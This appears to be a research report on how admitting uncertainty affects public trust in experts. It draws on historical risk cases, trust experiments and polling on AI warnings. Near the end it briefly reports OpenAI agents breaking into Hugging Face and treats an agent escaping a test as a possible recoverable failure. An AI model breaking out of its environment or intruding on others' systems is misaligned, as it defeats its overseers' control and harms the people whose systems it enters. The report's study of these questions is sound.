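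The residents could not repeat any of the biologists' experiments, but they could make opposing experts answer each other's arguments, and they could decide what precautions would satisfy them. This partly solves Hardwig's problem of what a layperson should do when experts disagree. The board also resembled a local committee with the power to close a nuclear plant, which in Slovic's study was the only good news that had much effect on trust.

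The historian Robin Scheffler disputes Asilomar's reputation as proof that scientists can govern themselves, according to OODA Loop. He argues that the meeting did not settle whether genetic engineering was safe, that its principles suited university research rather than industry, and that local rules, starting with those in Cambridge, later provided standards for companies. Cambridge then became a centre of the biotechnology industry, so strict rules evidently did not drive companies away.

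The feared epidemics never came, and the NIH relaxed its rules from the late 1970s as evidence accumulated that most of the experiments were harmless. Some of the scientists who had called for caution, including James Watson, later thought they had exaggerated the danger. The precautions may have been unnecessary, but nobody knew that in 1975. The researchers had delayed their work by months to guard against an outcome they could not rule out.

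### The Year 2000 computer fault

To save memory, many early computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year. In 1999, a program calculating the age of someone born in 1965 might subtract 65 from 99 and correctly get 34. A year later it would subtract 65 from 00 and get −65. Nobody knew how many bank, hospital and power systems would fail on 1 January 2000 because of this problem, often called Y2K.

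Programmers spent years checking and rewriting code to fix the Y2K bug. They understood the bug well and could test for it by setting a computer's clock forward. Their main difficulty was finding every instance of it in time. Computer owners had strong reasons to pay for the work, since a bank, for example, would soon lose its customers if it lost track of their money.

Less than four months before the Y2K deadline, Gallup (1999) found that most Americans expected only minor problems lasting a few days or weeks. At least 80% were confident in the preparations of local, state and federal government, compared with 49% for the governments of other developed countries and 19% for those of poorer ones.

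CBS News (1999) surveyed 722 adults in July and found that just over half thought the problem would not be fixed in time. Computer users were more pessimistic (56%) than people without access to a computer (40%). These results are compatible with the poll above, because a person could expect the federal government to be ready but someone else to miss the deadline. They could also expect some faults to remain without expecting much damage.

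The new year brought few failures. In CBS News' *Poll* (2000), taken on 2 January, only 1% of Americans reported any problem. Asked why there had been so few, 63% credited the time and effort spent on repairs, while 32% said the problems had not been serious to begin with. About a quarter had stocked up on food or water, and 61% had done nothing to prepare. Most of that 61% could have afforded some tinned food, so their inaction is some evidence that they relied on the repairs, but they may also never have taken the danger seriously.

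Public opinion of the repairs has become much less favourable. YouGov (2024) surveyed 1,000 American adults and found that only 25% of those who recalled being concerned, and 9% of those who had not been concerned, said that people had managed the problem effectively. Both groups were far more likely to call it an exaggerated problem that had wasted time and resources. Some of the difference from the 2000 poll comes from the wording, since a person can think the fault was real, the repairs worked and the warnings were still exaggerated. The 2024 respondents also included people who had been small children at the time. Still, more respondents approved than disapproved of how institutions such as banks and computer companies had handled the problem.

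According to the Star Tribune's *20 years ago today, Y2K came and went harmlessly*, the public came to see a successful repair as a joke or even a hoax. The quiet new year is in fact poor evidence of a hoax. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that the danger was real, and thinks that if it was, the repairs had a 95% chance of preventing serious failures. If it was not real, no serious failures would occur anyway. After a quiet new year, the chance that the danger was real is

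(0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5) ≈ 0.49,

almost the same as before. If the person thinks that the repairs had only a 20% chance of working, the figure falls to about 17%. The more faith people had in the programmers, the less a quiet new year should have changed their minds.

Better evidence that the Y2K danger was overstated came from countries such as Italy and South Korea, which prepared less and still had few serious failures. This suggests that some of the spending was wasteful. But these countries also benefited from software that companies elsewhere had already repaired, and they could fix many minor faults after the faults appeared. Faults that programmers missed occasionally did harm. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. The repairs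 clearly prevented many such failures, though nobody can say whether they prevented a disaster.

### Which part of the belief failed

The table compares the six cases by the four parts of the belief that experts are handling a risk.

| Case | Responsibility | Knowledge | Motive | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSE | Clear: government ministries | Weak, and officials overstated it | Fear of public panic | Strong, but inspectors enforced the rules poorly |
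| Fukushima | Clear on paper, but the regulator deferred to the company | Enough to see the danger | Protecting the industry and its reputation | Strong, but the regulator did not use it |
| L'Aquila | Clear: Civil Protection and its advisers | Nobody could predict an earthquake | A wish to calm people | None over the earthquake, some over people's precautions |
| Cumbrian sheep | Clear: the agriculture ministry | Wrong for the local soil | Protecting consumers, though farmers suspected a cover-up | Could ban sales, but not remove the caesium |
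| Recombinant DNA | Scientists first, then the NIH and the city | Weak, and scientists admitted it | Mixed: safety, and a wish to continue the research | Good over funded research, limited over companies |
| Year 2000 fault | Each system's owner | Good | Owners would bear many of the losses | Good, but with a fixed deadline |

Somebody was clearly in charge in each failure, so people who assumed this were right, but they were wrong to take it as a sign that the other parts of the belief were true. In three of these cases, greater scientific understanding would not have been enough without someone willing to act on it or report it honestly. The scientists advising on BSE and L'Aquila recognised that they might be wrong, but the officials who spoke for them left this out. At Fukushima, the company had calculated the danger and did little about it.

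Fear of panic was a motive in all three failures of reassurance. Panic can do real damage, and officials who warn of every remote danger will usually be wrong. But reassurance meant to prevent overreaction also discourages sensible precautions, such as removing spinal cord from meat or sleeping outdoors. Researchers have used experiments to study whether officials can admit uncertainty without losing the public's trust.

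The two successes do not prove that people can rely on experts who sound worried. The Year 2000 fault was unusually easy to manage because programmers could reproduce it safely and the owners of affected systems had much to lose if it wasn't fixed. The risk from recombinant DNA was harder to manage because nobody knew how large it was, but researchers could halt the work while they assessed it. Neither group had to keep a dangerous system running while learning how it worked.

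### Why famous cases mislead

People remember disasters much better than reassurances that turned out to be true. Suppose experts call 1,000 things safe and are wrong about ten of them, an error rate of 1%. If all ten mistakes become famous, along with five of the 990 correct judgements, someone who studies only the famous cases will find that experts were wrong two times out of three.

Inquiries add to the problem because investigators know the outcome. After Fukushima, they could pick out the one calculation that proved right from the many warnings TEPCO had received over the years about many dangers. The danger probably looked less obvious in 2008 than it does now, but that does not excuse the company, since its own engineers had made the calculation and the remedy was affordable. These cases also leave out companies that deliberately spread doubt about dangers they understood, as tobacco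 firms did.

Distrusting experts can also do harm. In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield suggested that the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella might cause autism. Health officials said the vaccine was safe, and large studies later confirmed it. But the BSE announcement had come only two years earlier, and many parents did not believe the officials. The share of young children in England who received the vaccine fell from about 92% in the mid-1990s to 80% in 2003–04, and measles returned. A parent who had concluded from BSE that official reassurances were worthless would have made the wrong choice about the vaccine.

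A fairer test would start with the reassurances rather than the disasters. Researchers could list every hazard that a government publicly called safe in, say, 1990, and find out what happened to each over the next thirty years. Even if 300 independent reassurances all held, that would rule out only error rates above about 1% by the usual statistical standard (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). People can tolerate that rate for dangers on the scale of a contaminated food, but it would be far too high for a danger from which a society could not recover.

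## What happens to trust when experts admit uncertainty?

Experts who admit they are unsure usually lose little trust, and sometimes gain some, if they say roughly how unsure they are. Vague admissions and public disagreement tend to reduce trust more. But most of the evidence comes from people reading about statistics, vaccines and similar subjects, where experts doubt a figure rather than their own ability to prevent a disaster.

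Admitting uncertainty can affect belief in the claim, trust in the speaker and willingness to act, sometimes in different directions. A patient whose doctor says that a drug fails in four cases out of ten may become less sure that it will help and less keen to take it, but more convinced that the doctor is honest. The officials who played down BSE worried mainly about what people would do, but an official who wants to be believed next time should also care about trust.

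### A range or a vague warning

The best-known tests are in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020). The researchers ran four online experiments with 4,249 people in Britain and a fifth on the BBC News website. In the first, 1,122 people each read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. The table paraphrases the three versions of the unemployment text and gives average ratings across all three topics, on a scale from 1 to 7.

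| Version | What the text told readers | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | An official report estimates that 1,484,000 people are unemployed | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Range | The same, with a minimum of 1,413,000 and a maximum of 1,555,000 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Words | The same, but the report admits some doubt, and the true number may be rather higher or lower | 3.51 | 4.19 |

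The range did not significantly change trust in the number or in the writers. The verbal warning lowered trust in the number by one point and trust in the writers by about a third of a point.

However, the range showed that the figure was wrong by no more than about 5% either way, while readers of the verbal warning had to guess the size of the error. Anyone who guessed 20% had good reason to trust the figure less.

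The size of the admitted uncertainty made little difference to trust. In the second experiment, doubling the width of the range, or changing "somewhat higher or lower" to "a lot higher or lower", did not significantly reduce trust. Calling a figure "estimated" had no effect in later experiments, apparently because readers did not notice that the word implied doubt. The fourth experiment used migration figures, which are more controversial. People who viewed immigration favourably trusted the figures more, but both sides reacted to the uncertainty in much the same way.

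Psychologists often report such effects as d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. If d is 0.2, a random member of the higher-scoring group will outscore a random member of the other group about 56% of the time, instead of the 50% expected if the groups didn't differ. Across the four online experiments, ranges lowered trust in the number by a d of 0.15. They lowered trust in its source by 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. Verbal warnings lowered trust in the number by 0.55 and trust in its source by 0.21.

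In October 2019, BBC News showed its readers one of three versions of a real article about a rise in unemployment from 3.8% to 3.9%. One version gave only the new figure, one called it "estimated", and one added that it could be anywhere from 3.7% to 4.1%, which meant unemployment might not have risen. Among the 1,531 readers who completed a survey, those who saw the range trusted the figure, the statisticians and the journalist about as much as the others. These readers had chosen to take part, about three quarters of them had a degree, and they already thought highly of the statisticians. The BBC also did not test the kind of vague warning that had reduced trust most in the online experiments.

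A larger study had similar results. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) showed COVID-19 statistics to 10,519 people. Adding a range lowered trust in the number only slightly, if at all, and did not affect trust in its source.

*The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent review of experiments on whether communicating uncertainty affects trust in the source. It combines 28 studies, 23 of which found no effect, and finds none overall. The result was the same in the seven studies without major flaws in their methods. One common flaw was that the comparison message also hinted at uncertainty, which would make any effect harder to detect. Most of the studies used invented speakers, so they cannot show how people react to an organisation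 they already like or dislike.

### Honest but less competent

An average effect of zero may hide opposite reactions. Johnson and Slovic (1995), in *Presenting Uncertainty in Health Risk Assessment*, noticed this in some of the earliest experiments on the subject. In three studies of 180 to 272 people each, they gave residents of Eugene, Oregon, invented news stories in which a government agency estimated a health risk, with or without a range. Discussing the uncertainty made the agency seem honest to some people and incompetent to others.

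The same person can have both reactions, because they can sensibly conclude that an agency has honest motives but does not know enough to be competent. *What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information* cites a study in which 66% of participants thought a source was more honest because it had discussed the uncertainty in its numbers. A question that asks only whether a source is "trustworthy" may not separate judgments of honesty from judgments of competence.

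Reactions also depend on what people think science is. Johnson and Slovic found that many people were unfamiliar with uncertainty in science, and those who saw it as a normal part of good science judged the scientists more favourably. Rabinovich and Morton (2012) later found that people who regarded science as a continuing debate responded better to uncertainty about climate change than people who expected science to uncover absolute truths. Explaining why experts are unsure might therefore help, at least with people who would otherwise take doubt as a sign of bad work.

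### Why disagreement does more harm

Much of the harm attributed to uncertainty comes from experts contradicting one another. Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, examined 68 experiments with 38,947 participants and sorted the messages into four kinds, with their technical names in brackets in the table. An effect is positive if it increases belief, credibility or willingness to follow advice, and negative if it decreases any of them.

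| Kind of uncertainty | Example | Effects found |
|---|---|---|
| Margin of error or probability ("technical") | The sea will rise by 7 to 15 cm | Positive or none |
| Known gap in knowledge ("deficient") | Nobody has yet studied the long-term effects | Mixed |
| General possibility of revision ("scientific") | This is the best information we have, but it may change | Mixed, in very few studies |
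| Expert disagreement ("consensus") | Some scientists think the chemical is safe and others do not | Often negative, never positive |

Margins of error have a good record, with one exception. Gustafson and Rice report no negative effects for them, but their own list of results includes Johnson and Slovic's experiments, which found lower ratings for expertise.

The review's definition of a negative effect combines all three outcomes, and separating them makes disagreement look less damaging to trust. Gustafson and Rice list 17 papers in which disagreement had a negative effect, often on several measures. Ten found that people became less convinced or less supportive of the claim. Ten found that people thought experts were less certain, which may only mean that they had understood the message. Four found that the message or its source lost credibility, and two found that people became less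 willing to act. There is more evidence about belief than about trust, but not every study measured every outcome, so these counts don't prove that belief suffers more.

Disagreement between experts may damage belief more than a margin of error does because it gives people evidence against the claim. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a dam failing at 10%, with a margin from 5% to 15%. A listener can still take 10% as the best guess. If a second expert says 60%, a listener who trusts both equally and averages their answers gets 35%. The listener also knows that at least one expert is badly wrong, and probably cannot tell which.

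People also seem to dislike disagreement among experts more than uncertainty that the experts share. An earlier review, *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles et al., 2019), describes research on the credibility of experts discussing whether aluminium causes Alzheimer's disease. The experts lost more credibility when half said that studies showed a link and half denied it than when they all agreed that the matter was uncertain. Neither case gives the listener a clear answer, but when experts disagree, some of them must be wrong.

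The harm to trust is usually small and does not always occur. *The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics* (Gustafson and Rice, 2019), an experiment with 2,247 Americans, found that disagreement among experts had some negative effects when the subject was climate change, but not when it was dangerous machinery or labels on genetically modified food. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combined 43 papers and estimated an effect of −0.12 for disagreement. It also found that admitting gaps in knowledge slightly raised credibility, by 0.09.

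Aklin and Urpelainen (2014) varied the share of experts who supported an environmental policy. More agreement among experts increased support for the policy among people with high trust in scientists but reduced it among those with low trust. Gustafson and Rice suggest that near-unanimity confirmed the low-trust group's suspicion that the experts were colluding.

### More trust, less acceptance

Openness about a vaccine's drawbacks can make people trust health authorities more but want the vaccine less. Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) found both effects in preregistered experiments, reported in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*. More than 13,000 people took part, half Danish and half American, according to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*.

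These effects are compatible, because someone who thinks an official is honest has more reason to believe the official's bad news. Petersen and colleagues also found that vague reassurance lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories, without making people more willing to have the vaccine.

*Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) reports two other experiments, which compared messages meant to persuade with messages meant to inform. The researchers rewrote official British texts about COVID-19 vaccines and nuclear power to give both benefits and risks, describe the uncertainties and the quality of the evidence, and correct likely misunderstandings.

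The vaccine experiment compared 1,959 unvaccinated adults. The balanced text did not significantly change their trust in the information or its producers, or their intention to be vaccinated. This differs from what Petersen and colleagues found, perhaps because people were also responding to the good news in the balanced text, which included the results of a typical clinical trial.

In the nuclear experiment, 1,034 people read about plans for a new power station. Those who read the balanced text trusted its producers more than readers of the persuasive text trusted theirs (4.63 against 4.35 on a seven-point scale), but they supported the power station less. The researchers had not asked about support beforehand, so they could not tell whether the persuasive text had increased it or the balanced text had reduced it. An organisation that judged its message only by support for the project would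 choose the persuasive text, even though people trusted its producers less.

Sceptics, who doubted that the vaccines were safe or disliked nuclear power, trusted the balanced text and its producers more than the persuasive ones, but the roughly 14% of people who were most enthusiastic about vaccines trusted the persuasive text slightly more. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) suggest a possible explanation in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*. They expected people to lose trust when experts express doubt about evidence that supports what those people already believe, and to be more receptive to doubt about evidence that contradicts it.

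Sceptics' own explanations also suggest that they mind omissions. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general, and about 61% of these, or about 21% of everyone surveyed, felt important information had been missing. But people don't always know why they hold an opinion, and someone who already disliked vaccines may have been quick to blame officials.

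### When a confident claim turns out to be wrong

Most experiments measure trust right after a single message, before anyone can find out whether it was true. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) had participants later learn that the message was too optimistic. In November 2020, they asked 328 people in Britain to imagine a government representative announcing a COVID-19 vaccine. Half read a confident announcement that the vaccine was 60% effective and would significantly reduce infections. The others read that it was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data did not allow a more precise estimate, and that it would "hopefully" reduce infections. Everyone then read that, according to the most reliable research, the vaccine was only about 40% effective.

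At first, the two groups trusted the representative equally, thought the vaccine about equally effective and were equally willing to get it. After the bad news, all three ratings fell in both groups, but they fell further among those who had read the confident announcement. The confident-announcement group then trusted the representative less (d = 0.34) and thought the vaccine slightly less effective (d = 0.22). The difference in willingness to be vaccinated (d = 0.20) was not quite statistically significant.

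The cautious announcement was also wrong, since 40% was outside its range of 50% to 70%. People seem to have credited its speaker for admitting that the estimate might change. They may also have been less disappointed because the speaker had promised less. Batteux and colleagues changed several parts of the announcement at once, so they could not tell which part protected trust.

Other studies have had broadly similar results. In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues tested how 800 people responded to an invented statement by a health authority that a new vaccine had no link to heart inflammation. When new evidence overturned the statement, the authority kept more trust if it had admitted uncertainty. In research cited by Batteux and colleagues, people learned that a terrorist attack had happened and then saw earlier forecasts of it. They thought forecasters who had expressed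 uncertainty were more credible and less to blame. But a study of geological forecasts found no such advantage.

A speaker who cares only about trust should therefore consider how likely the claim is to fail. Suppose an admission costs an amount c of trust if the claim holds up, but leaves the speaker with 0.34 more trust if it fails. Admitting the uncertainty is better on average if the chance of failure is greater than

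c ÷ (c + 0.34).

Van der Bles and colleagues found that a verbal warning lowered trust by 0.21. With a loss that size, the chance of failure would have to exceed about 38% for the warning to preserve trust on balance. Giving a range lowered trust by only 0.03, which reduces that threshold to about 8%. These figures come from different experiments, so they are only a rough guide, and trust is not the only reason to tell people the truth. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025) also advises health officials to consider long-term effects, which may differ from the immediate reaction.

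### Scientists who admit what they don't know

People may also judge whether an expert is generally willing to admit ignorance or error. Psychologists call this intellectual humility, which involves being aware that one's knowledge and beliefs may be limited or wrong. *The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists* (Koetke, Schumann and colleagues, 2025) examined this trait in five experiments and surveys with 2,034 participants.

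In one experiment, 317 people read about an invented scientist, Susan Moore, who was developing treatments for long COVID. Some read an article in which a colleague said Moore was "not afraid to admit when she doesn't yet know something". Others read that she was "not afraid to assert what she knows", and a third group read neither description. In another experiment, 369 people read about an invented psychologist who studied conversations between political opponents. The table shows the average trustworthiness ratings on a seven-point scale.

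| Experiment | Humble | No description | Overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long COVID | 6.43 | 6.17 | 5.62 |
| Political conversations | 6.46 | 5.98 | 5.33 |

The humble scientist was always the most trusted, but arrogance lowered trust more than humility raised it. In the long COVID experiment, the difference between the humble scientist and the one with no description was not statistically significant. People also believed the humble scientist's research more than the arrogant scientist's, and they were more willing to follow the psychologist's recommendations when the psychologist was humble.

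One reason may be that the scientist had not admitted anything specific. Readers learned that she would admit ignorance if necessary and that her research had produced a useful result, which is more reassuring than hearing that the treatment might not work. Koetke and colleagues also cite earlier research in which scientists who admitted specific mistakes seemed more trustworthy. But a scientist who corrects an error shows some competence as well as honesty, because she has found the error and now knows better, while admitting to an unsolved problem can show only honesty.

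### From statistics to loss of control

A developer who says "we do not know whether we can control this" is admitting uncertainty without giving a number. Among the messages researchers have tested, this most resembles the vague warnings that, in van der Bles and colleagues' experiments, lowered trust. It also resembles statements that evidence is poor. In *Effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making*, people who read that the quality of evidence was uncertain reacted much as if it were low, trusting the information less and relying on it less even when the message explained why. *The effects of quality of evidence communication* found that calling the evidence for wearing eye protection against COVID-19 low-quality, rather than high-quality, reduced trust, which in turn reduced people's intention to wear it.

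Two studies of uncertain dangers found opposite effects on trust. Nakayachi and colleagues (2018) found that people trusted scientists more when an earthquake risk estimate came with an explanation of its limits. But when Han and colleagues (2018) told some of 2,701 people about an imaginary pandemic in which scientists were unsure how well a vaccine would work, this lowered trust and willingness to be vaccinated. According to Gustafson and Rice's review, it also lowered perceived risk. If the same happened with AI, an admission of uncertainty meant as a warning could leave some people less worried.

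A range would be an obvious remedy but is hard to give honestly for loss of control. Statisticians can calculate a margin of error for unemployment because they know how they chose the people they surveyed. No comparable method exists for an event that has never happened. A developer who put the chance of losing control at between 2% and 6% might keep more trust than one who said "we don't know", but would be claiming knowledge that nobody has. Experts who gave their honest estimates would also reveal how widely they disagree, and disagreement is the kind of uncertainty with the worst record on trust.

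When an AI developer admits doubt about control, the admission also reflects on its competence more directly than in most experiments. Controlling what it builds is part of a developer's job, whereas statisticians who count unemployed people aren't expected to find them work. The conflict Johnson and Slovic describe between honesty and competence should therefore be sharper for AI than for statistics, because the admission could do more damage to perceived competence.

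In the vaccine studies, willingness to act meant accepting what the experts recommended, so officials had reason to fear that candour would reduce it. With AI, it might instead mean supporting stricter rules or refusing to use a product, and doubt about whether AI is under control could encourage both. Kerr and colleagues' nuclear experiment is a closer comparison because it measured support for a risky project. If AI follows the same pattern, a candid developer would gain trust but lose support for its plans.

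Admitting uncertainty before things go wrong probably helps AI experts too, since the advantage depends on people comparing what an expert said with what happened. It would be useful after a recoverable failure, such as an agent escaping from a test, but a developer's reputation for honesty would hardly matter after an irreversible loss of control.

Trust gained through candour could also mislead people. Among the BBC's readers, ratings of the statisticians' trustworthiness and competence were strongly correlated (0.80). If people judge AI developers in the same way, some may trust a company more for admitting that it cannot guarantee control of its AI, and so become more confident that it will keep control.

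## How has the public taken AI researchers' warnings and admissions?

Most Americans share at least some of the fears of AI researchers who warn of catastrophe, but most also distrust the company leaders who now give similar warnings. Experts' statements helped bring the idea of an AI catastrophe to public attention after 2014, and in experiments, reading about it made people think it somewhat more possible. But majorities were already worried before AI's leading executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, and polls show no clear change of opinion afterwards.

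### How warnings about AI spread

Hugo Neri and Fabio Cozman analysed Twitter data from 2007 to 2018 to find out when people began to associate AI with risk. They found that people mostly associated it with existential risk, which became a popular subject after the last quarter of 2014. They attributed this to experts' public statements rather than to any disaster. Not all of these experts specialised in AI. In December 2014, for example, the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that AI could end the human race.

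Neri and Cozman used the theory of the social amplification of risk, which Roger Kasperson, Paul Slovic and others proposed in 1988. It tries to explain why the public reaction to a danger can be much larger or smaller than the direct harm. The process starts with a signal, such as an accident or a scientist's warning. Journalists, campaigners, officials and friends pass the signal on, and each chooses what to emphasise and what to leave out, so the danger may seem larger or smaller by the time most people hear of it. People's reactions then have effects such as new laws, higher insurance costs or a loss of trust, and news of these can start the process again. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 killed nobody directly, but it led to much stricter regulation of American nuclear power.

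With AI, the warnings came before any comparable accident. Neri and Cozman counted new companies and institutes among the warnings' effects, as well as a White House policy initiative. OpenAI is one such company. Its founders started it in December 2015 partly out of concern about AI's dangers, and its staff now give warnings themselves.

Twitter is a poor guide to what the public thinks. The Pew Research Center found in 2019 that about 22% of American adults used it, and that the most active tenth of these users wrote 80% of the group's posts. About 2% of American adults therefore wrote most of these posts. Posts that mock a warning also link AI with risk, as frightened posts do. Neri and Cozman did not trace who shared whose posts, so their argument that experts drove the change depends partly on timing.

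*Exploring the dynamics of interaction about generative artificial intelligence*, by Hara, Kim and colleagues, compared experts' posts on the same site with the public's replies. This is closer to measuring a reaction, but people who reply to experts online are also an unusual group.

### The extinction statement of 2023

On 30 May 2023, leading AI scientists and chief executives signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Many Americans were already worried. A Monmouth University poll in January 2023 found that 55% were at least somewhat worried that AI could one day threaten the existence of the human race, up from 44% in 2015. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll two weeks before the statement, 61% thought AI could threaten humanity's future.

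After the statement, the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules on AI, found that 76% of voters thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race and 70% agreed with the statement's main claim. These figures don't show that the statement persuaded anyone, because pollsters asked different questions and some surveyed voters rather than all adults. ChatGPT's release six months earlier and a March open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models could also have influenced opinion.

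Some influential institutions played the warning down, which in Kasperson's theory weakens the signal. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how people assess extreme risks in public debate, describes an editorial in the journal Nature that urged readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". A week later, the Washington Post called the danger "purely hypothetical" and quoted critics who compared belief in it to a religion. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords considered such fears exaggerated but did not rule out a catastrophe.

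### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Nature's editors worried that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024.

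Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups' texts would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be.

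The table shows how reading about existential threats changed these ratings. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If none were true, testing them all at a 5% false-positive rate would produce three or four false positives on average, so they adjusted the p-values.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
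| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was somewhat more capable of causing a catastrophe. Only one of the seven results on immediate harms suggests that the headlines distracted people from those harms. That result just missed the usual cut-off for statistical significance, and the larger third study did not reproduce it. If anything, reading about extinction may have made people slightly more worried about AI in general.

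Participants rated existential harm as less likely than immediate harm, but expected both to have about the same impact. Someone who took extinction literally would presumably rate its impact higher than that of biased software. Some participants may have found extinction too remote to take seriously, or given every serious harm a high score.

These results answer only part of Nature's objection. Governments have to divide limited money between dangers, a trade-off people don't face when they rate each danger on a questionnaire. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human-like, similarly says the experiments are good evidence that extinction warnings don't distract individuals, but leave open whether the warnings affect funding, expertise and what regulators attend to. Participants also gave their ratings soon after reading,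 so the effect may not have lasted.

### Does it matter who gives the warning?

Hoes and Gilardi varied the subject of the warning, but not who gave it or how sure that person sounded. No published experiment appears to have randomly varied either of these in a warning to the public about AI.

The closest study is Field's survey of AI experts, which randomly assigned each respondent a passage by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy or Leopold Aschenbrenner, or an ordinary news article about AI. The passages differed in argument as well as author, so either could explain any difference in reactions. If Field divided the 111 respondents evenly, each passage had about 28 readers, enough to reliably detect only large differences, of about three quarters of a standard deviation or more. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) measures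 the public's opinions on losing control of AI, among other subjects, but it examines whether human-like wording affects people, not whether it matters who is speaking.

A better experiment would use one short warning and attribute it at random to a chief executive, an employee who has just resigned or a university researcher. Half of each group would read that the speaker was certain, and half that the speaker was unsure. Researchers would need about 400 people for each of the six versions, or 2,400 in all, to detect a difference as small as 0.2 standard deviations between any two. They should measure fear of AI separately from trust in the speaker, because a warning could increase one without the other.

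### The slowdown call of September 2026

In early September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. On 12 September, Dario Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for a global slowdown to give work on preventing risks time to catch up. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly agreed. The four biggest laboratories took nine hours to endorse a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Others in the industry soon disagreed, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

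A Quinnipiac University poll reported on 30 September that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. In the same poll, 30% wanted AI companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. A CBS News poll from 18 September, *Will AI harm humans?*, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that they wanted to slow AI's development but not stop it.

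Quinnipiac found that 52% of people were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own. The poll came only about two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

The September warnings did not noticeably change how people expected AI to affect their own lives. The table shows answers to a question that Quinnipiac asked three times.

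| Effect of AI on day-to-day life | April 2025 | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More harm than good | 44% | 55% | 53% |
| More good than harm | 38% | 34% | 34% |
| No opinion | 18% | 11% | 13% |

Pessimism rose by 11 points in the year before March 2026 and was about the same in September. The Quinnipiac University Poll gave a margin of error of 3.3 points for March. If September's was similar, the margin for the change between the two polls is about 4.7 points (3.3 × √2), so the true change could be anything from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 3. The question was about daily life, so someone could become much more afraid of extinction without changing their answer. Quinnipiac published no earlier figure for fear about human survival.

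Polls on the pace of AI also show no rise in concern. In an Economist/YouGov poll in May 2026, 71% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast (Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026). In an AP-NORC poll published in October, 64% thought so, while 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). The pollsters used different samples and may have offered different answers, so the lower figure is not good evidence that concern fell.

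Even a clear change in public opinion in September would not show that the warnings caused it. News of the July break-outs was still spreading, Donald Trump was arguing against a slowdown, and data centers had become an issue in the midterm elections. The whole country could hear about all of these, so researchers had no unexposed group for comparison. Opinion may also have been changing gradually, as it had over the previous year. A survey that followed the same people over time would help, especially if it recorded who had heard the warnings and what they thought beforehand. But people who follow AI news differ from people who don't, and might have changed their minds without the warnings.

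### Honesty, advertising or a bid for favourable rules

A warning from an AI developer can be an honest statement of fear, an advertisement for a powerful product, an attempt to get rules that suit the company, or all three at once.

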